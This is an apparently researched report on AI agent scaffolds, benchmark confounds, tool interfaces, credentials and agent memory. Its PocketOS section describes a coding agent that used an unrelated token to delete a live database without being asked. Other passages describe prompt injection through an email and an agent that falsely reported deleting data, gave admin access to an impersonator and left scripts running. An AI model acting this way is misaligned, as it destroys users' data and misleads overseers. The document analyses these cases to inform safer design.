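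Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran a controlled comparison of three models and three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model. Changing the scaffold also reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a half-point gap, which is one solved task in 200 runs.

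More importantly, the researchers picked three models that were already close together on a coding leaderboard. This is a fair test for a buyer choosing among similar models, but it limits how much difference the model can make. The difference between model generations is much larger. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, both using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

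### Equal scores, different costs and different tasks

Two scaffolds with the same accuracy can cost very different amounts to run. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one scaffold and records both accuracy and price. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that prices at fixed performance fall about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold reduction equals roughly two years of progress.

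Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether scaffolds or models explained more of the variation in scores. After they accounted for price and benchmark, knowing the scaffold improved predictions of the score more than knowing the model did. Lewontin's warning applies here, because this result describes the mix of models and scaffolds on one leaderboard. As they acknowledge, many of their comparisons also depend on one baseline, a general scaffold in which the model does everything by writing Python. The choice of baseline matters because nearly any scaffold would look very good against one with no tools.

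*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a controlled test with 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of them in a scaffold called Goose and 50% in one called OpenCode. For each solved task, Goose used about 28,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. If the full gap is real, a fixed token budget would complete about 40 times as many tasks in Goose, so the choice of scaffold can affect a model's real-world power even when accuracy is nearly the same.

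The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and these differences held for both models in the study. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or reached its limit on turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Someone supervising these agents would have to check OpenHands-SDK's answers more carefully.

A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of Nadgir and colleagues' 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved 12 of the tasks in only one of the two. With the best scaffold for each task, it would have solved all 39.

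Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for the same effect in about 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They separated differences in total score from differences in which tasks a system solved. Models and scaffolds were about equally likely to matter more for total scores, but there was an 84% probability that scaffolds mattered more for which tasks were solved. So a new scaffold may well let an agent do some tasks it couldn't do before, and stop it doing others, while its total score hardly changes.

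On a scale from 0 to 1, the nine benchmarks ranked complete systems with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but ranked the models alone with a reliability of 0.148 to 0.841. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty comes from testing each model in too few scaffolds.

Scaffolds can also affect whether an agent follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer and 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. The choice of scaffold had no detectable effect on deepseek-v4.1-flash. The paper used 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold, so the evidence that the effect differs between models is only suggestive.

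### Why METR found almost no difference

In February 2026, METR compared its own simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured the *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes about half the time. It then repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the data to check how reliable the results were. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

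METR looked for errors that might have lowered the commercial scaffolds' scores. It re-scored correct answers that the grading code had rejected for stray spaces. It also quadrupled the token budget for Claude Code, which hardly changed the result. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present to reply. Both products are mostly for people who check in on the work, but METR's tests run unattended.

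This result conflicts less than it seems to with the large gaps found elsewhere, mainly because the baselines differ. ReAct and Triframe are competent scaffolds, whereas the weakest scaffold in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment had no retries, context compression or checks, so the others had a lot to add. Mature scaffolds tend to perform similarly. Vats and Golev's three scored within 8 points of one another, and Hu and colleagues' handful of simple components came within about 2 points of Claude Code on ProgramBench. The first few good components seem to provide most of the gain.

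Tasks also differ, particularly in how many decisions they leave to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download pages of trade data from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the records. The original scaffold did all of this in fixed code. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

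The scoring was also flawed because it gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers left the decisions to the models and checked whether the records were correct, eight models that had been impossible to tell apart scored from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Fixing only the scaffold or only the scoring was not enough to separate them.

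Leaderboard data are also hard to interpret because teams don't choose scaffolds at random. A team with a better scaffold may also have worked harder on its prompts or submitted later. A scaffold's name alone is also a poor guide to what the team ran. In Liu and colleagues' audit, three entries with the same scaffold name and model solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, presumably because the scaffold had changed between submissions.

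A model may also perform best in the scaffold it was trained in. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, improving both in a way outsiders can't easily copy. Claude did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's 44-point advantage in Codex CLI is also consistent with this idea. But Opus 4.6 got its perfect score in another developer's scaffold, and METR found no benefit from Claude Code. METR notes that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 it didn't test, might make better use of Codex. Joint training is a plausible explanation for some of the gaps, but nobody has isolated its effect yet.

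How much a scaffold depends on a particular model would matter for security as well as for benchmarks. A thief who steals only the model or only the scaffold gets much less if the two depend heavily on each other, but a leaked scaffold that works well with any model could improve many systems at once. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the code for Claude Code leaked by accident in March.

### Do better models absorb the scaffold?

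Many people expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how this could happen. A weak model may need step-by-step instructions that a stronger one can do without. Developers can also train new models on recorded runs from a good scaffold, so that the scaffold's methods become part of the model's weights.

On familiar coding tasks, the evidence mostly suggests that better scaffolds help stronger models less. Hu and colleagues compared published SWE-bench results and found that replacing mini-SWE-agent with a fuller scaffold, OpenHands, added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model's smaller room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference, because OpenHands also removed a smaller share of its failures (16%, compared with 29% for the weaker model).

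In tests on bug fixing, the advantage of a full-featured scaffold fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among DeepSeek models, the scaffold did little for the weakest, helped the middle ones most, and added only 0.6 points for the strongest. A model apparently needs some capability to use a complicated scaffold, and with more capability it stops needing one.

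The pattern reversed on larger, more open-ended work. When the task was to build a whole program, only the newest models reliably gained from the full-featured scaffold. This could be an earlier stage of the same hump, with the gains shrinking later as models get stronger. Companies may also have trained their models specifically on bug fixing, which has been a benchmark focus for years. If so, the shrinking gains on bug fixing come partly from that training, and we shouldn't expect the same on other tasks until models get similar training on them.

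Before the GAIA experiment, Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With crashed runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as absorption would suggest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest model, had the largest. A statistical test across all the data rejected the prediction. The differences in tools and the disabled reasoning mode make the size of the Opus gap doubtful, but the result still counts against any general rule that better models need less scaffolding. A model may stop needing its scaffold on easy tasks while still benefiting from it on hard ones.

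Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further and argue that models won't absorb the scaffold's work on long tasks. They note that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved, and that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them. They also argue that the scaffold determines how the system recovers from errors, so a better model can make fewer errors but can't improve recovery. This seems too strong, because their best scaffold checks the model's work after every step, and a better model might do the same checks unprompted. Their argument about context is more convincing, because a model can't use information that the scaffold has removed.

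A strong model may also design the scaffold for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies this arrangement and suggests that models and scaffolds will improve each other. Human engineers would then have less to do, but the weaker model's results would still depend on its scaffold.

The parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions and forced planning, are the most likely to disappear. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* argues that any task longer than the context window will still need some scaffold. Any task with an effect outside the conversation will also need one, because a program has to execute the model's tool calls.

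## Code execution, computer control and the credentials behind them

How much a single tool call can do depends on the interface behind it, and agents mostly use three kinds. The first is a *typed API call*, like the refund tool in the online shop. An API is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and "typed" means that each argument has a declared form, such as a number for the amount. The second is a *shell*, which runs any command the model writes. A code interpreter does the same for programs in a language such as Python. The third is *computer use*, in which the model reads screenshots and sends back mouse clicks and keystrokes, often in a web browser.

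| Interface | What the agent can express | What a program can check beforehand | What someone can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed API call | Only the operations a developer listed | The operation, its arguments and the caller's credential | Whatever the service provides a reversal for |
| Shell or code interpreter | Anything the user account on that machine can do | The text of the command, but often not its effects | Edits to files with saved earlier versions, and little else |
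| Screen and browser | Nearly anything a person could do in the same software | The position of a click, and sometimes the label under it | Whatever the software lets its users undo |

Zhu and Cai point out that the typed call is the easiest to check, but it can pass every check and still be wrong. A $40 refund on order 1182 is a valid call even if the broken item was in order 1128. Ten separate $45 refunds each pass a $50 limit, although the shop would never have approved $450 at once.

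When an agent controls a computer through its screen, the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that a short delay can be enough to cause an error, because the screen may change after the model has seen it. They also warn against treating clicks as minor actions, since one click can confirm a deletion. Developers accept these problems because a lot of software has no usable API. Screen control also makes supervision easier, provided somebody is watching. According to *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025), a user can watch each click and step in, whereas API calls usually run out of sight.

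Shell commands leave better records. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a shell returns text, such as error messages and lists of changed lines, which suits a language model and which a reviewer can read. Programmers also tend to keep code under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can reverse an agent's edits. But version control can't undo a command that stops a service, changes a remote machine or sends data to a stranger.

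### Screen control has caught up

Until recently, agents were too poor at operating a screen for the choice of interface to matter much. Zhu and Cai cite the original results on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, in which the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks and humans completed 72.4%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several leading models have scored above the human level on a later version of the test.

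In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model the same operations through either a screen or an API. The tasks involved moving through simulated buildings and picking out objects in 3D scans and videos. Across four sets of tasks, the model's scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other, and each interface produced the higher score on two sets.

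A larger comparison found bigger gaps, for an instructive reason. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, tested agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. However, the command-line agents weren't free to write their own code. They could change things only through ready-made commands for each application, which makes the setup closer to a typed API than to an open shell. In a sample of their failures, 94% came from commands that were missing or didn't work as described. When the researchers repaired the commands, success rose to 69.3%. (They used the test's own answer checks to decide what to repair, so this is an upper bound.)

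A narrow interface fails mainly when it lacks an operation the agent needs, but leaving operations out is also what makes it a safeguard. The safeguard weakens if the agent also has a browser, because an agent that can't call "delete account" through the API may still be able to open the settings page and click the button. Zhu and Cai therefore want the same policy to cover both the API and the browser.

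Agents still make mistakes on long tasks. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and Xiong, 2026) found that they lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification. They rarely had trouble using the controls.

### One permission that contains many others

A user who lets an agent run Python on a laptop also lets it read and delete the user's files, start other programs and install new ones. If the laptop is online, the agent can send requests to any server. An agent that can read a key from a file and send requests can perform every operation the key authorises, including operations for which it has no dedicated tool.

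A rule can inspect a typed call to delete a file because the file's name is in the arguments. Inspecting a program is harder because it may work out the file's name as it runs, or download more code and run that. No general method can read every possible program and correctly decide what it will do, which follows from a result in computer science called Rice's theorem. Reliable limits therefore have to act where the effects occur: in the operating system, on the network or at the server that receives the request.

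Developers often choose code execution to make an agent more efficient rather than to expand what it can do. The descriptions of hundreds of tools fill a model's context window. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an agent that writes code and loads only the descriptions it needs uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000. Varda and Pai add in *Code Mode* (2025) that models write code better than they make tool calls, because their training data contains a lot of real code and few real tool calls.

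Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, describes in *Code Mode* (2026) an MCP server that gives an agent access to the company's entire API through two tools, one to search for operations and one to execute code. Someone reviewing the agent's tool list would see only two entries, even though they cover everything from a site's web address to its stored files.

How much an AI model can do by running code depends on where the code runs. A Python program that could only do arithmetic in a sealed sandbox could empty a mailbox on an office laptop. In Varda and Pai's design, the code runs in a sandbox with no internet connection and can reach only the services a developer has connected.

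An agent with a shell can also write new tools for itself. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with mini-SWE-agent, the bare scaffold from the experiments on software components, and added instructions for making tools. After each step, the scaffold prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. If so, the model saves a script and runs it later like any other command. On one task, it wrote a program to display library catalogue records that were otherwise unreadable. Across four models, the change raised the share of bugs solved in SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

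These scripts made the agent better at using the shell permission it already had, but gave it no new access. The original scaffold could have run the same scripts. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) describes other systems that keep such tools for later tasks. An agent's practical abilities can therefore grow while its permissions stay the same.

### What people install for their agents

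The best public data on the access people give agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a directory called Smithery for MCP servers and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that weren't working servers or didn't clearly define their tools. That left 19,388 servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026, with 177,436 tools.

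Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model also labelled each server as narrow-purpose (for example, limited to one service) or general-purpose (for example, a web browser or arbitrary code). People agreed with these labels 72% of the time.

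Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on two large public software registries, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers. Over 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, though the chart in the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, starts at 24%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the general-purpose downloads were of tools that could act. Growth in browser and computer control drove much of the change. Among the tools that developers publish, by contrast, about half only read data and 36% act.

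The download figures are better evidence of the access people give agents than of what agents do with it. A download records an installation, and a developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day may install the same server every day. The figures leave out servers that run remotely and the connectors built into chatbots. They also count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a browser server with 20 action tools adds 20 uses to the action total, even if the agent never clicks anything. Part of the rise to 65% could therefore come from how developers package their tools. Code interpreters, by contrast, are undercounted, because each counts as one tool however many things the agent does with it.

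AI systems also help to build these tools. The institute found signs of AI help in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 55% in January 2026, and Stein's paper reports 62% for February 2026. The signs include a coding agent's name on a change to the code and a settings file for such an agent. These figures miss help that left no trace. They also include servers built mostly by a person, so they don't mean that agents are extending their own access unprompted.

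A newer count, *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) by the AI company Cohere, found 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in May 2026. That is almost four times Stein's total, but Cohere searched seven directories, so the difference isn't all growth. Only 2.6% of the tools could carry out a complete task from the US government's database of occupations. Cohere didn't measure downloads, so its count can't update the 65% figure.

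Stein expects this kind of monitoring to become less informative. A count of tools can't show what an agent does with a browser, and it will miss any tool an agent writes for itself and never publishes.

### How credentials carry authority

A tool lets an agent send requests, but a credential determines which requests succeed. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through code with an API token. Removing the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open.

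Many tokens work for anyone who presents them. The server can check what a token covers (its scope), but not whether the holder was supposed to have it or what the owner meant it for. The scope is therefore the only part of the owner's intention that the server can enforce.

A browser session is usually broader, typically allowing everything the user can do on the site. After a user logs in, the website stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, which sends it with every later request. An agent that controls this browser needs no password, and the website treats its clicks as the user's own. Railway, which hosts software for developers, lets users view and revoke their active browser and command-line sessions, but they have to remember to check.

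An operating system normally runs a program with the rights of the person who started it, so a coding agent on a developer's laptop can open any file the developer can, including files that contain keys. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*, meaning that the program's rights apply to everything it does, and it never has to specify which right it is using or for what purpose.

The classic example of the danger involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The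 user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote the statistics on the company's authority and the debugging output on the user's, and it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is to pass the program a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user could then hand over only files that the user was allowed to change. (Security engineers call such a reference a *capability*, which has nothing to do with how capable a model is.)

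Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's argument to AI agents, and prompt injection fits it well. An email might contain the sentence "forward the latest invoice to this address". The sender can't open the user's mailbox, but the agent reading the email can, and it would carry out the sender's request with the user's authority. An agent is also easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, because it reads its user's wishes and a stranger's text in the same stream, whereas the compiler received the file name in a separate slot.

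Varda and Pai's sandbox comes close to Hardy's solution. The model's code receives an object already connected to one service, while the token stays outside the sandbox, as in Anthropic's hosting service for agents. But the code can still misuse the connection. If the token allows deletion, so does the object, which is why Cloudflare tells developers that code execution doesn't replace authorisation.

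### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. No attacker was involved. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database.

The two companies' accounts differ. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data had survived. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's account after the recovery. Railway had a reputation to protect, but it knew far more than PocketOS did about how Railway's systems had behaved.

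According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that Railway attaches to a service. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, which named the volume and the delete operation. The volume held the live data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

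Abdelwahab confirms that the token was valid and that Railway's API handled the request like any other. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their services, delayed the same kind of deletion by 48 hours so that users could change their minds. The API had no delay and no undo, so the typed call was the hardest of the three interfaces to reverse in this case, even though it was the easiest to check. Railway knew that the API and dashboard differed, and an employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread, to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

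Railway lists four kinds of token. An account token covers everything the user can reach, a workspace token covers one workspace, a project token covers one project or a single environment within it, and the fourth kind gives an outside app the particular permissions a user has granted. Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one could do everything. The PocketOS token was an account token, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating one didn't make the choice between kinds obvious.

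Both accounts may be largely right. As Railway describes them, the first three kinds of token are limited in where they work but not in which operations they allow. If Crane's domains pointed to the live service, even a project token would have needed access to the live environment and might still have been able to delete the volume.

The backups seemed to disappear too. Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, and Crane quotes its documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS fell back on a copy that was three months old, and Crane spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even if a customer doesn't ask for them. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's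 entire database* (2026) quotes a message from Crane on 27 April announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions.

### What the model did and what the access allowed

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it used a token it had not been given for this job. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a model generates such text after the event, and it may not describe what produced the action. The request the agent sent is better evidence, and both companies reproduce it. If the agent did guess, that matches what Yuan and colleagues saw in their tests.

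PocketOS had instructions against destructive commands, and Crane says Cursor's instructions had a similar rule. The rule the agent quoted was about version-control commands and didn't mention databases. Like the shop's "never refund more than $50", these were only instructions to a model. Crane also points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, which evidently didn't stop this one.

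The agent's access let a bad decision destroy the database. If the token had allowed only changes to domains, Railway's server would have refused the request. If the API had already had the dashboard's delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion. If the token hadn't been on the machine, the agent would have had to stop or keep looking. A more careful model with the same token would have asked Crane about the mismatch and done no damage. As with Lewontin's wall, it makes no sense to divide the loss into percentages, because it depended on both the model's decision and its access.

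The two kinds of fault need different fixes. A careless script or a tired engineer could have caused the same loss with that token, and Railway's delay now protects against those as well as against agents. A more careful model lowers the risk only in the tasks where somebody uses it. Greater skill might raise the risk, because the agent needed some skill to find the token and write a working request, and a weaker model might have given up at the mismatch.

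Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. PocketOS's agent could run commands on a machine that stored an account-wide token, so it could have called Railway's API directly, regardless of which tools the MCP server offered.

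## Memory and continuous operation

The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database came from another job but still worked. Lasting authority like this is one of five things that people call persistence, and an agent can have any of them without the others. Zhu and Cai warn against treating them as interchangeable. For the online shop's refund agent, they would look like this:

| What lasts | Where it sits | In the shop |
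|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | The text the scaffold sends with each call to the model | The customer's messages so far |
| Stored memories | Files or a database | A note that this customer also received a broken item in March |
| Resumable task record | A log of finished and unfinished steps | "Refund approved, payment not yet confirmed" |
| Learned skills | Saved programs or written procedures | A script that matches photos of damage to orders |
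| Lasting authority | Credentials and account settings | A payment key that still works next month |

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the difference between context and stored memory caused trouble. For two weeks early in 2026, twenty researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to chat apps, files, a shell and a schedule. They used Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and each had its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access.

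One agent, Ash, had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. One of them demanded that it delete the names. Ash removed them from its memory files and announced that the record was gone, but another researcher found that Ash could still identify the person who had complained, because the name was still in the conversation context.

An agent can also lack context it needs. When a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then tried the same false name in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier exchange. This time Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

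A scheduled agent may keep changing live systems under a policy that its owner has since dropped. Zhu and Cai therefore want lasting permissions to come with renewal conditions, budget limits and a way to revoke them.

All five are outside the model's weights, so an agent can keep them when its model changes. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Claude, and also to a new host and a new chat app. Their software pauses the agent, saves and validates a checkpoint, connects the replacement parts, reloads the saved state and resumes the agent. The agent kept its identity, its memory and the ID numbers of its old task records. When a company upgrades its agent this way, the new model starts with everything the old one had accumulated.

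### How an agent writes, finds and compresses memories

OpenClaw keeps its memories in ordinary text files. According to Shapira and colleagues, the process has four parts:

1. *Loading.* On every turn, the scaffold puts a fixed set of files into the model's context, including operating instructions, notes about the user and a checklist. By default it cuts each file off at 20,000 characters. It loads the long-term memory file only in private sessions.
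2. *Writing.* The agent adds running notes to a new file each day and puts lasting facts and decisions in the long-term file.
3. *Retrieval.* A search tool looks through all the memory files for matching words and for similar meanings.
4. *Compression.* When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold shortens it. Just before that, it runs a hidden turn that prompts the model to save anything important. It does this once per compression, and not at all if the agent can't write to its workspace.

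*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as turning recall into recognition. The model only has to use the right passage when the scaffold supplies it, rather than produce a past fact from its weights. This works only if the agent wrote the fact down and the search finds it. Loaded memories also take up context that the task or a skill's instructions might need. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, memory from one session to the next was fairly unreliable.

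OpenClaw agents can edit all of these files, including their own operating instructions. A note an agent writes on Monday can therefore work as an instruction on Tuesday, even if the owner has not read it.

### What wakes an agent

In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days from an agent whose identity outlasts any single task. In both cases, the model runs only intermittently. An "always-on" agent is an ordinary program that keeps running and calls a model when something happens.

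In OpenClaw, the trigger may be an incoming chat message or email. It may also be a *heartbeat*, a check-in that runs every 30 minutes by default. At each heartbeat, the scaffold prompts the model to work through its checklist, and if nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed reply that the user never sees. A *cron job* starts a task at a set time, such as a briefing at 7 a.m. The task can run in a separate session and use a different model.

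Agents can also leave code running between calls to the model. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival game, deliberately allows this. On a real machine, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking a file for changes. Ash wrote two scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources among the problems but left the scripts running.

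The agents rarely used the schedule to pursue goals on their own. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Many scheduled tasks also failed to start because of bugs. An upgrade on 10 February fixed some of these bugs, but the researchers still saw no agent use the schedule to plan its own work without explicit instructions.

### Voyager's skill library

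An agent can get better at a job by adding to its files while its weights stay fixed. The classic demonstration is Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built to play Minecraft. They used GPT-4 through its ordinary interface, without training it further. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's current equipment, then wrote a program to carry it out. The scaffold ran the program and returned the game's messages and any errors, and GPT-4 revised the code. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager saved the program in a skill library. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

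The library indexed each program by the meaning of its description. For a new task, the scaffold retrieved the five most relevant programs and added them to the prompt, so new programs could build on old ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the library's contribution by running the agent again without it. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds each version needed, over three runs.

| Goal | With library | Without library |
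|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (one run of three) | Never |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 | 36 (two runs of three) |
| Golden sword, new world | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket, new world | 21 | 27 |
| Compass, new world | 18 | 26 |

The library made little difference at first, when it was nearly empty, but without it the agent's progress levelled off later in the game. In the new world, the agent started with no items, but the version with the library kept its programs and needed 22% to 47% fewer rounds than the version without it. The programs also helped a different scaffold, AutoGPT, which solved none of the four new tasks on its own but solved three of them at least once with Voyager's library.

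Three runs is a small sample, and the diamond tool result compares one success with none. The model also mattered a great deal. The agent found 5.7 times as many different items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5.

Agents can also pass skills to each other. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug taught another, Mira, to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because the site blocked Mira's machine, which also had no browser. Doug then suggested another address for the same papers, and that worked. This was one case, and people had helped Doug learn the skill.

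Newer projects run for much longer than Voyager did, but they provide less evidence of what memory adds. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) describes one researcher's agents, which accumulated 502 memory-related files and 57 skill files in 115 days. The counts don't show how many files were useful. *AIvilization v0* (2026) gave tens of thousands of simulated agents separate short-term and long-term memories, and reports that their profiles developed coherently over long periods. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform that runs groups of agents for weeks, argues that short tests can't measure what agents do over such periods. Zhu and Cai, who reviewed work published up to August 2026, found much better evidence that agents can finish bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations for weeks or months.

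### Why recovery matters

Voyager depended heavily on checking its own work. When Wang and colleagues removed the second copy of GPT-4, the number of items the agent discovered fell by 73%. A simple calculation shows why checks matter so much in long tasks. Suppose each step has a probability p of an error that ruins the task, and checks repair a share r of these errors in time. If errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps is

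P = [1 − p(1 − r)]ⁿ

An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong, with no checks, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If checks repair nine in ten of those errors, it succeeds 90% of the time. Halving the model's error rate without adding checks would raise the success rate to only 61%. Even with the checks, though, the success rate falls back to 37% when the task has 1,000 steps.

A resumable task record also lets an agent recover from an error without starting over. If the scaffold detects every error but can't repair any, an agent that restarts from the beginning each time needs about 173 steps on average to finish a 100-step task. An agent that saves its progress every ten steps and returns to the last save needs about 106. For a 1,000-step task, the averages are about 2.3 million steps without saves and 1,057 with them. Saving progress can therefore make a long task practical for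 a model that would otherwise almost never finish it.

One misread instruction at the start can spoil every later step, and a checker that runs on the same model may misread it too. Some actions also cannot be undone. For example, a saved record of PocketOS's task would not have restored the deleted volume.

### How long people let an agent run

People often stop an agent, or make it wait for approval, before its reliability becomes the limit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) includes data on Claude Code turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

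The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and watch the work, stepping in when necessary.

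Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. It has three main reasons:

- The longest turns grew smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that Anthropic would expect if capability were the only cause.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
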